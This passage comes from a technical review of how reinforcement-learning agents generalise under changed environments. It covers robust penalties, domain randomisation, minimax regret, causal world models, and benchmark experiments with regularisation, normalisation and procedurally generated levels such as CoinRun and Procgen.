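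Derman and colleagues can also derive the penalty from a set of plausible errors. If the rewards in a state may move by a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$, the matching penalty is $\rho\lVert\pi_s\rVert$, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in that state. In the two-action example, swapping the two rewards moves them by a distance of 0.141. With $\rho$ set to that value, the best policy picks the better action 79 per cent of the time.

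### Changed dynamics need a different penalty

In the cliff example, the floor changes and the rewards do not. Policy penalties are much weaker insurance against this kind of shift. Derman and colleagues prove that a penalty on the policy alone corresponds to uncertainty about rewards with known dynamics. To cover uncertain dynamics as well, they add a second term, which makes the whole penalty in state $s$

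$$\rho_r\lVert\pi_s\rVert+\rho_P\,\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert.$$

Here $v$ lists the values of all states, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\rho_P$ is how far the transition probabilities may move. The second term is large whenever values are large, even if every state has the same value. This is because the set includes changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to one, so the agent is partly protecting itself against environments that cannot exist.

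The penalties are useful in practice because they save computing time. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues took 0.02 seconds to evaluate one policy with the penalties, and 54.8 seconds to get the same values by solving the adversary's problem at every step.

The method requires the adversary to choose its changes separately in each state, which poorly models a single friction coefficient that applies to the whole floor. It also requires the changes to be small. On a grid of 48 cells with a discount factor of 0.99, $\rho_P$ has to stay below 0.0015. Removing the 10 per cent of random moves from the cliff experiments shifts the outcome probabilities of a single move by 0.087, nearly sixty times that limit.

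Eysenbach and Levine have a result for changed dynamics too, but it gives a lower bound on the worst case instead of an exact match. It also requires the agent to train on a different, more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next state. An agent trained with an entropy bonus on the ordinary reward has no such guarantee for that reward. Computing $\bar r$ also takes some knowledge of the dynamics, except where every state is equally random.

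The set of permitted dynamics leaves out some ordinary shifts. Eysenbach and Levine's measure of the difference between two environments becomes infinite if a transition that occurs in training is impossible in deployment. This excludes the cliff experiments, where random moves occur in training but never in deployment, and also a new wall across a path the agent used to take. They illustrate their theory with a simulated robot that pushes a puck around a newly added barrier, but the theorem does not cover that case. Their informal explanation still applies, since the entropy bonus had taught the robot several routes and the barrier blocked only some of them.

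### When training on many simulators transfers

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models a simulator as a set of $M$ environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. One of these environments is the real one. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks an environment uniformly at random, and the agent isn't told which. The paper assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward, and the policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode.

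Chen and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall in the real environment is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $D$ limits the average number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If every pair of environments differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the shortfall grows much more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

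The proof begins with a policy designed by hand. When the environments differ clearly, this policy tries actions that tell them apart, rules out the environments that do not fit the results, and then follows the best policy for the one that is left. Suppose the hand-designed policy never loses more than $C$ in any environment. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss over the $M$ environments is at most $C$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one environment is at most $MC$.

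The hand-designed policy works only because it has memory. Suppose an agent has two levers, and the left one gives a point per pull in one simulator while the right one does so in the other. (Chen and colleagues note that their results extend easily to rewards that vary.) Over 100 steps, an agent without memory loses at least 50 points in one of the two simulators, whatever mixture of levers it chooses. An agent with memory can try one lever and switch if it gives no point, so it loses at most one point.

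The agent also has to be able to recover from its tests. Chen and colleagues show that if the agent cannot leave some states, its loss can be proportional to $H$, which is about as bad as possible. The cliff grid allows recovery because a fall sends the agent back to the start, but a robot that falls off a real ledge may not be able to try again.

This bound is loose, like the bound on the rational risk gap. With ten environments, $D=10$, rewards between 0 and 1, and the unknown constant set to 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss for episodes shorter than about 1.7 million steps.

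When parameters such as friction vary continuously, the number of environments is infinite, so Chen and colleagues replace it with $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the share of training episodes whose parameters are close to the real ones. If an engineer randomises five parameters independently and a tenth of each range counts as close, only one episode in 100,000 is close on all five, which multiplies the main term of the bound by 100,000. Doubling the width of every range multiplies the main term by another 32. Wider ranges make it more likely that the real environment is included, but they weaken the guarantee if it already was.

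### Fitting the simulators to recorded data

One way to raise $\nu$ is to choose the ranges using data from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that takes $N$ recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ over the simulator's parameters $\xi$. The fit maximises

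$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big],$$

which is the log-probability of the recordings under the randomised simulator.

They prove that, as the number of recordings grows, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. In the earlier example of a robot on a floor with friction 0.8, the range would move to 0.8 and narrow to a point. Once half of the training episodes use the real environment, the averaging argument of Chen and colleagues limits the loss to $2C$ instead of $MC$. But by then much of the variety has gone, so the theorem supports using an accurate simulator more than it supports using a varied one.

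The convergence depends on what the recordings contain. Recordings of a robot standing still contain no information about friction, and in that case Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the fit approaches the set of parameters that would have produced the same data. If no setting of the simulator matches reality, the fit converges to whichever wrong settings explain the recordings best. The theorems also describe what happens with unlimited data, so they do not give the loss of a policy trained after ten thousand recorded transitions, which an engineer would need to know.

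### What the training levels leave unsettled

Chen and colleagues assume that the real environment is one of the training environments, or close to one. In a game that generates its levels at random, a new level is almost never one the agent has played. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that the agent then faces a hidden uncertainty about which world it is in, even when it can see everything in the level, because many possible worlds are the same on the training levels but differ on the others.

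They formalise this as a problem in which a world $\mathcal{M}$ is drawn at the start of each episode from $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$, the probability distribution over worlds given the training evidence $\mathcal{D}$, and the agent has to act without knowing which world was drawn. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average score in this problem equals its expected score in deployment. The best policy for this problem generally uses memory, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy on the training levels, and that policy doesn't need memory.

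To illustrate the difference, imagine an agent that faces four doors, one of which leads out, and a picture on the wall that indicates which. The agent loses a point for each wrong door it opens, and stays where it was. In training, it learned to read every picture perfectly, so it never opened a wrong door and never had to learn what to do after a mistake. A new level has an unfamiliar picture, and on the evidence from training, the four doors have probabilities of 49, 25, 25 and 1 per cent of being the right one.

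| Policy | Average number of wrong doors |
|---|---|
| Always open the most likely door | 10.2 (if the episode stops after 20 attempts) |
| Open any door with equal probability | 3 |
| Best policy without memory | 2.24 |
| Try the doors in order of likelihood, never repeating one | 0.78 |

The policy that was perfect in training is the worst of the four. In 51 per cent of such levels it opens the same wrong door until time runs out. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory opens each door with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, here about 39, 28, 28 and 6 per cent.

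Ghosh and colleagues saw the same failure in a trained network. They gave a DQN pictures of clothing to label. It had up to 20 attempts per picture and lost a point for each wrong answer. When its first answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer on every remaining attempt.

Entropy bonuses are easier to justify here than in the single choice between two actions, because an agent that can try again but cannot remember what it tried does better on average by randomising. If the agent gives the first action an 88 per cent chance of being right and the second a 12 per cent chance, its best policy without memory is the 73–27 split from the first example.

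However, an entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere, while the best policy is random only where the agent is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce performance. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row, and the exit lies after either ten lefts or ten rights, with equal probability. Any other path leads back to the start. The best policy without memory chooses the first turn at random and then keeps going the same way, so it gets out on half its attempts. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of turning the other way at each of the nine later choices, it gets out on only 19 per cent of its attempts.

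The hidden uncertainty also limits how far value loss can fall. Ghosh and colleagues describe two equally likely worlds and two bets. Each bet pays 1 in one world and loses 2 in the other, and the agent may also decline to bet. Among policies without memory, always declining has the lowest average value loss. That loss is still 1 at every step in either world, because the agent passes up the bet that pays there.

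### The minimax regret guarantee

The argument of Ghosh and colleagues requires probabilities for environments the agent has never seen, and nobody knows those probabilities. Minimax regret doesn't need them, because it compares policies only by their largest regret in any environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, minimax regret picks a policy that does so.

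Let successes score between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, and failures between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. The guarantee requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure, $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$, to be larger than the spread of scores within either class.

In the proof, a policy that succeeds wherever it can has a regret of at most $S_{\max}-S_{\min}$ where success is possible and at most $F_{\max}-F_{\min}$ where it is not. Both bounds are smaller than $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$, so it cannot be a minimax-regret policy. For example, if successes score 10 to 12 and failures 0 to 1, the first policy's regret never exceeds 2, while the second's reaches at least 9.

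Impossible levels don't harm training that minimises the largest regret, because no policy can have much regret in them. If training instead maximises the lowest score in any environment, an unsolvable level sets that score for every policy, and the agent has little reason to improve elsewhere.

The guarantee covers only the environments that the designers' generator can produce. It also assumes that a policy always gets the same result in a given environment, so it does not rule out a policy that fails one time in a hundred. A policy that succeeds in all of these environments may not exist, as in the lever example when the agent has no memory.

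Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers success and failure but not small losses, such as the loss from the detour on the cliff grid. In practice, algorithms designed to achieve minimax regret also have to estimate the best possible result, because it is rarely known.

### Robustness and causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, conclude that an agent that already copes with many shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model describes which quantities influence which others, and how strongly.

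The shifts Richens and Everitt consider are interventions, which force a variable to some value, or transform it in a fixed way, and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. They prove that, for almost every environment that meets their conditions, anyone who knew the agent's best policy under every mixture of such interventions could reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects the reward. If the policies fall short of the best by up to $\delta$, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small $\delta$ its error grows in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these shifts.

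The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on and gets a point for a correct bet, and the lamp is normally on 80 per cent of the time. The agent learns that someone will switch the lamp off with probability $q$. A good agent bets on "on" as long as $0.8(1-q)$ exceeds one half, so it changes its bet at $q=0.375$. An observer who sees only that change can recover the original probability by calculating $0.5/(1-0.375)=0.8$. By combining interventions on several variables, the observer can also work out which variables influence which.

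This affects which variations are useful. Suppose that all the slippery floors in a simulator are blue. If training randomises the slip rate and the colour changes with it, the episodes will be varied, but an agent can still do well by relying on the colour. It will then go wrong on a dry blue floor. Training can separate the two only if it changes one without changing the other. No number of extra episodes from the original simulator would help. Richens and Everitt make the same point about ordinary prediction. They argue that data in which two quantities vary together is generally not enough to establish which one causes the other, and that without this knowledge no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every shift.

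The theorem shows that an agent without a causal model cannot be robust to all the shifts considered, not that varied training produces such a model. The set of shifts is very large, since it includes interventions on every variable in the environment, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have only part of the model. In the theorem, having a causal model means only that a causal diagram could be worked out from the agent's behaviour, so the network need not store anything that looks like one.

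Richens and Everitt's theorem has two exclusions that matter for reinforcement learning. First, it covers only tasks, such as betting on a lamp, in which the agent's decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines its reward. This rules out tasks like walking along a cliff, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue many goals, and adds that an agent concerned only with its next step can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities. Second, Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover changes to the reward, so it cannot show whether an agent that always found its goal in the bottom-right corner learned to seek the goal or the corner.

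### Assumptions that trained networks break

Most of these guarantees apply to the policy that is best by some criterion, which training a network seldom finds. In the cliff experiments, even the best group of regularised DQNs averaged −41 where −13 was possible. If training ends with an average reward that is $\eta$ below the best, Chen and colleagues' argument limits the loss in the real environment to $M(C+\eta)$ instead of $MC$. With 1,000 simulated environments, an average shortfall of only 0.1 points, which would hardly show in the training score, could be a shortfall of 100 points in the real environment and none in the others.

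Many of the proofs also assume that an agent's policy in each state can be chosen independently of its policy in the others. A network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that improves its behaviour on slippery floors can alter its behaviour on dry ones. Sharing weights can help, because it is how a network generalises to states it wasn't trained on, but the theorems don't describe this effect.

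A further difficulty is that Chen and colleagues assume the agent makes the best possible use of its history. A standard DQN sees only the current state, and giving a network memory does not ensure that it learns to test its surroundings. In the doors example, memory would not help an agent trained only on pictures it could read perfectly, because it would have no wrong guesses to remember from training.

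All the guarantees also cover only environments or changes that someone specified in advance. A simulator that does not model water cannot represent a wet gripper, whatever its friction setting. A network's behaviour outside the training range depends on details of its training that none of these proofs include.

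## Experiments with regularisation in games and simulators

Researchers mostly have to find out by experiment how trained networks behave outside their training range. Before 2018, those working in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) seldom tested regularisation. They trained and tested most agents in the same game, where fitting the game too closely does not lower an agent's score.

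### New levels in CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the far left, has to dodge obstacles, and earns a single fixed reward for reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on 500 levels with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. With only a small entropy bonus, the agents scored 99.16 per cent on the training levels and 80.25 per cent on new ones, a generalisation gap of 19 points.

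L2 and dropout both narrowed the gap, but L2 narrowed it more. The best settings were an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴ and a dropout rate of 10%, and agents with dropout needed longer training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each signal by its mean and spread over a batch of examples, also raised test scores. Data augmentation, which here meant covering parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles, raised them too. Combining L2, batch normalisation and augmentation was only slightly better than using one of them, so Cobbe and colleagues suspect that they address similar causes.

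Randomness helped more than any of these. A larger entropy bonus improved test scores, and so did replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones. Random moves change what the agent experiences in training, so the second result is partly evidence for varied training.

Using a larger network also improved scores on new levels. A smaller three-layer network trained on the same 500 levels scored 97.85 per cent in training but only 70.54 per cent on new levels, ten points below the larger one. Limiting a network's size is therefore not a reliable way to prevent overfitting.

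Regularisers have not ranked consistently in CoinRun. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) added several methods to L2-style weight decay and augmentation. Batch normalisation did worst, although Cobbe and colleagues had got their best agent by combining it with weight decay and augmentation.

### New modes of Atari games

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQNs on the default modes of four Atari games. They then ran the agents, without further training, in nine other modes that the games' designers had included for human players. The regularised agents used both dropout and an L2 penalty. All scores below are averages over five runs.

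| Game and new mode | Default mode: plain | Default mode: regularised | New mode: plain | New mode: regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and busier traffic | 31.4 | 25.9 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Freeway, same traffic, harsher collisions | 31.4 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 31.4 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 20.6 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 9,034 | 6,506 | 82 | 117 |
| Hero, start at a later level | 9,034 | 6,506 | 34 | 30 |
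| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 | 34.1 | 43.4 | 31.0 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 623 | 259 | 456 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields, wider ship | 699 | 623 | 140 | 146 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 699 | 623 | 179 | 290 |

Regularisation lowered the score in all four default modes and raised it in seven of the nine new ones. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Farebrother and colleagues tuned the strength of the regularisers on Freeway, in experiments that included two of its new modes. In the new modes of the other three games, four scores rose and two fell, and all six changes were smaller than two standard errors.

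The regularised agents were a better starting point for further training. After another 50 million frames in the level-5 mode of Hero, a regularised agent scored 4,105 on average and an unregularised one 497. An agent trained from scratch in that mode for 100 million frames scored 5,027, so regularisation made earlier training easier to reuse but did not produce a higher final score.

### Training and testing in the same environment

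Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, tested regularisers without changing the environment. They trained simulated robots on nine tasks, such as making a humanoid walk, with four algorithms and five runs of each combination. They counted a regulariser as helping if its average score minus one standard deviation was above both the unregularised average and a minimum score, and as hurting if its average plus one standard deviation was below the unregularised average.

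| Regulariser on the policy network | Helped (% of cases) | Hurt (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| L1 (penalises the absolute size of weights) | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| Dropout | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Weight clipping (caps each weight) | 30.6 | 5.6 |
| Batch normalisation | 13.9 | 66.7 |

Liu and colleagues tuned the strength of each regulariser, which makes it less likely to harm performance. Nearly all the harm from dropout and batch normalisation occurred in on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data the current policy has just gathered. Both methods make the network behave differently when gathering data than when learning from it. Algorithms that reuse old data can tolerate that mismatch, and dropout helped on five of nine tasks in the one such algorithm tested.

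The most striking result was for PPO on the humanoid task, where L2 raised the average score from 3,485 to 8,148, while an entropy bonus raised it only to 3,805. The default settings had failed on this task, so part of L2's gain came from compensating for poor settings, but L2 also helped when Liu and colleagues varied the settings at random.

L2 regularisation helped in 58 per cent of cases when applied to the policy network, but in only 17 per cent when applied to the value network alone. This fits poorly with Qian and colleagues' argument that regularisers work by limiting the complexity of the value function. Later work on normalisation, however, found that the value network mattered a great deal.

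### Normalisation becomes standard

Much of that later work uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm in which a critic network estimates action-values and an actor network is the policy. The critic learns from targets that include its own estimates, so one overestimate can lead to a larger one.

Layer normalisation limits this. If it gives the $n$ signals in the critic's last hidden layer a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the length of that list of signals is $\sqrt{n}$. An ordinary ReLU step afterwards can only shorten it. The critic's output then satisfies

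$$|Q(s,a)|\le \lVert w\rVert\sqrt{n}+|b|,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset of the output layer. With 256 units, weights of total length 0.5 and no offset, no state or action can get an estimate above 8, however unfamiliar it is. The bound can still grow during training if the weights do.

For *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with ten runs each. Layer normalisation was essential for making a simulated dog trot and run, which agents of this kind had generally failed to learn. It did very poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks, where spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, worked better. Both kinds of normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Weight decay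 did little on its own but worked well with periodic resets of the whole network.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise reports that layer normalisation improved results almost uniformly across a suite of reinforcement learning tests, while batch normalisation and L2 regularisation interfered with learning. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies layer normalisation as the most important design element of a critic of ordinary size.

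Newer designs also constrain the weights. If normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the size of its weights, doubling the weights halves the gradient. With plain gradient descent, the step is then half as large and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. Learning therefore slows as the weights grow, even if the learning rate setting stays the same. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes rescaling the weights to a fixed size at regular intervals, which removes the effect. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps both the weights and the signals between layers at unit length.

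Ablations, which remove one component and measure what changes, show that the value of normalisation depends on the task. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a critic without normalisation failed almost entirely at inserting a peg, at all four settings tried. Layer normalisation and unit-length normalisation worked about equally well. In *FastDSAC* (2026), removing layer normalisation badly disrupted training on humanoids with 61 action dimensions, but training stayed stable without it on tasks with fewer than 30. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied normalisation to both networks. With PPO, this either reduced the variation between runs or raised their scores, but with SAC the variation stayed the same or grew.

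*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026), one of the latest ablations, compared SAC critics with and without layer normalisation on a simulated two-legged walker, using 32 pairs of runs. An automatic check for runaway value estimates flagged 17 of the 32 runs without normalisation and none of the runs with it. But normalisation also made healthy runs much worse. In the 15 pairs where neither run was flagged, the runs with normalisation ended with about a third of the return of those without it.

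### Simpler functions or steadier training

Researchers disagree about why these methods help. One explanation is that a regularised network learns a simpler function, which works better on inputs outside its training data. *SimBa* (2024) takes this view and describes a network design that includes layer normalisation and favours simple functions more than a standard network does. SAC with this design kept improving on humanoid tasks as the networks grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters. Simplicity here refers to the function the network tends to learn, so even a very large network can learn a simple one.

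Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found, in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, that high critic error on held-out experience was the main cause of poor performance on simulated control tasks. They also found that successful earlier methods kept this error low.

The optimisation explanation is that regularisers make training steadier, which improves the agent everywhere, including in its training environment. *XQC* (2025) analyses how sharply the critic's training error curves in different directions. When the curvatures are very unequal, a step small enough for the sharpest direction makes almost no progress in the others. Batch normalisation, weight normalisation and a different error measure together made the curvatures much more even. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how layer normalisation may also help by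 reviving units that have stopped responding to any input.

One way to separate the explanations is to copy a regulariser's effect on the training updates without constraining the network, as Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues did in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their experiments, normalising a single layer of a DQN raised its mean score over 54 Atari games from 358 to 720 per cent of the human level, and its median from 119 to 178 per cent. The researchers then worked out that normalisation divides the gradients by the layer's stretching factor $\rho$, and built a version that does only this, without normalising the network.

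Their optimiser, Adam, already divides each gradient by its typical size, so most of the change cancels:

$$\frac{m/\rho}{\sqrt{v}/\rho+\epsilon}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\rho\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The remaining effect is to multiply $\epsilon$ by $\rho$. As $\rho$ grows, this shrinks the steps, mostly for weights with small gradients. On simplified versions of Atari games, this change alone recovered the gain from spectral normalisation. It also worked when applied to all hidden layers, whereas networks with spectral normalisation on all hidden layers failed to train. Gogianu and colleagues found that the normalised networks were often no smoother than ordinary ones, and that smoothness correlated only weakly with score.

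This is strong evidence for the optimisation explanation of spectral normalisation, but only for scores in the games the agents trained on. Repeating the experiment on CoinRun, with separate scores for training levels and new levels, would show whether the altered updates also improve generalisation.

Recording training and test scores separately also helps test the explanations. Steadier training should raise both scores, whereas reducing overfitting may raise the test score while the training score stays level or falls. In CoinRun, the unregularised agents already scored 99 per cent in training, so the gains on new levels cannot have come from better training scores. Freeway also fits the simplicity explanation, since the default score fell while the others rose. The humanoid result of Liu and colleagues involves no new environment, so it cannot reflect a smaller gap between environments.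 They argue that it still involves some generalisation, because the agent meets only a fraction of the possible states in training. On Taxi and Cliff Walking, L2 improved rewards more consistently than it narrowed gaps, which fits the optimisation explanation better.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured training scores and scores on new layouts for agents that trained in ten rounds, with a change of environment between rounds. In a gridworld where agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones, layer normalisation prevented the usual decline in training scores, but its effect on new layouts was inconsistent. When the input pixels were reshuffled between rounds, agents with layer normalisation did worse on new layouts than agents with no remedy. Continually pulling the weights slightly towards fresh random values as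 well corrected this. But in CoinRun, layer normalisation was among the three most effective methods.

Held-out critic error, the measure Li and colleagues used, may not indicate memorisation either. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) points out that each update on training data can also move the targets for experience the critic has not seen, which raises the held-out error. Larger networks generally had lower errors on both training and held-out data, whereas one would expect memorisation to get worse with size.

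The evidence suggests that different explanations apply to different methods. Normalisation seems to work mainly by stabilising training, with better generalisation as a less reliable side effect. L2 regularisation and dropout can reduce overfitting to particular levels or modes, although L2 sometimes also helps an agent learn a single task.

### Smooth policies and perturbed observations

Some regularisers penalise the policy for changing much when the observation changes little. Suppose a vehicle should turn its wheels fully when it is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and ideally not at all beyond 0.6 metres. Its steering has to go from 0 (straight) to 1 (fully turned) within 0.1 metres, so a sensor error of 0.05 metres can change it by half its range. If a penalty caps how fast the steering changes at 2 per metre, the same error changes it by at most a tenth of its range. But the vehicle has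 to start turning 1 metre from the obstacle, so it takes a wider path than it needs to.

Good decisions often require abrupt changes. Gogianu and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where the same move may be harmless at one moment and lose the point at the next, when the ball is close to the paddle. They also tried a direct penalty on how steeply the value function changes. Even after careful tuning, the penalty generally lowered scores and at best made no difference.

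Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, describe how this conflict led researchers to enforce smoothness only locally, around the observations the agent meets. They found that the original local method smoothed too little because its implementation did not match its theory. Their corrected version gave smooth motion while still controlling the agent well on several tasks.

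Adversarial perturbations are a harder test than sensor noise, because an attacker chooses the change that does the most damage. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) trained an adversary to distort the observations of policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations. Policies with a smoothness penalty had consistently higher worst-case returns than ordinary ones, and policies trained against the adversary did no better. The penalised policies did worse when there was no noise. This drop in returns may differ in reinforcement learning, where a critic learns from its own estimates, which imitation avoids.

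Varied training images, combined with regularisation, can make agents more resistant to attack. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed CoinRun images through a randomly chosen filter during training and penalised differences between the network's internal signals for the filtered and original images. They then attacked the agents by changing each pixel very slightly, in the direction that made the agent's preferred move less likely. On the training level, the attack cut the success rate of an ordinary PPO agent from 100 to 61.5 per cent, and that of the agent trained on filtered images from 100 to 88 per cent. On a larger set of levels, the ordinary agent succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time under attack and the other agent 84.4 per cent. In a three-dimensional maze, both agents lost about half their score. The attack takes a single step and is weaker than a trained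 adversary.

### When both scores are poor

Like the rational risk gap, the generalisation gap can be small because an agent does equally badly in both settings. Excessive regularisation can cause this. Farebrother and colleagues observed something similar in Freeway, where scores at high dropout rates stayed flat in both the training mode and the new modes, perhaps because the network had learned to favour certain actions regardless of the state.

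The same problem affects their main results in a milder form. In Breakout, the unregularised agent scored 72.5 in training and 43.4 with hidden bricks, a gap of 29.1 points. The regularised agent scored 34.1 and 31.0, a gap of 3.1. The gap was almost 90 per cent smaller, but anyone who judged by the gap alone would choose the agent that scored lower in both modes.

Normalisation can also be too strong. In deep networks, normalising more than half of the layers lowered the scores of Gogianu and colleagues' agents, because a network constrained in every layer can represent fewer functions. It is sensible to choose a regulariser's strength by the agent's score in one set of new environments, and then to measure the result in a separate set.

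### Changes the test does not include

The agents compared in these experiments differ only in the regulariser and the random seed, so a consistent difference in their scores is good evidence that the regulariser caused it, in that game and at that regularisation strength. Most comparisons use only three to ten runs per setting, which is enough to detect large effects.

The results carry over poorly to other kinds of change, even within one game. Lee and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on a single level, then tested them with only the background style changed. They used the L2 and dropout settings that Cobbe and colleagues had found best. With new backgrounds, the plain PPO agent succeeded in 34.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 34.1 per cent with L2, 31.5 per cent with batch normalisation and 25.3 per cent with dropout. None of the three helped, although all had helped with new levels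 after training on 500 levels. The agent trained on filtered images succeeded in 78.1 per cent of attempts.

Training on more levels did not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on new levels whose backgrounds, floors and obstacles had unfamiliar styles. Even with the rectangle augmentation that Cobbe and colleagues recommended, the agents' success rate was 39.8 per cent, about half that of Cobbe and colleagues' unregularised agents on new levels in familiar styles.

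Goal misgeneralisation also cannot show up in the CoinRun scores, because the coin is always at the far right of the level, just as the goal in the cliff example was always in the same corner during training.

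## Experiments with varied training in games and simulators

Regularised CoinRun agents did better on new levels, but not when the background changed to a style they had never seen. Varied training addresses that weakness more directly by including such changes in the training environment. Games with automatic level generators suit these experiments because the experimenter can set exactly how many different levels an agent trains on.

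### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the larger of their two networks.

| Training levels | Training levels: success | New levels: success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.9 |
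| 1,000 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.2 |

The gap nearly closes at 4,000 levels. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million in the same number of steps, so an agent with 4,000 levels played each one roughly 500 times. It had plenty of opportunity to memorise them, but it still learned a way of playing that worked on other levels.

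The number of levels needed depends on the game. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find its way through a maze and sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The gap there was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and fell below one point only at 64,000.

More variety can help even when agents already score almost as well on new levels as in training. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered over a larger level, agents with 6,400 training levels scored 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. Agents with unlimited levels scored 16.0 in training and 15.9 on new levels, the latter an improvement of about 40 per cent. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on some levels that help it with others.

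In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained PPO agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. Larger networks did better, as they had in CoinRun alone, and a small network common in Atari research almost completely failed to learn.

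The experimenters also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, which is roughly how Atari agents train. The agent always began on the same level, moved on when it completed one, and started again when it failed. It rarely got past the twentieth level. Most agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

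### What held-out levels can show

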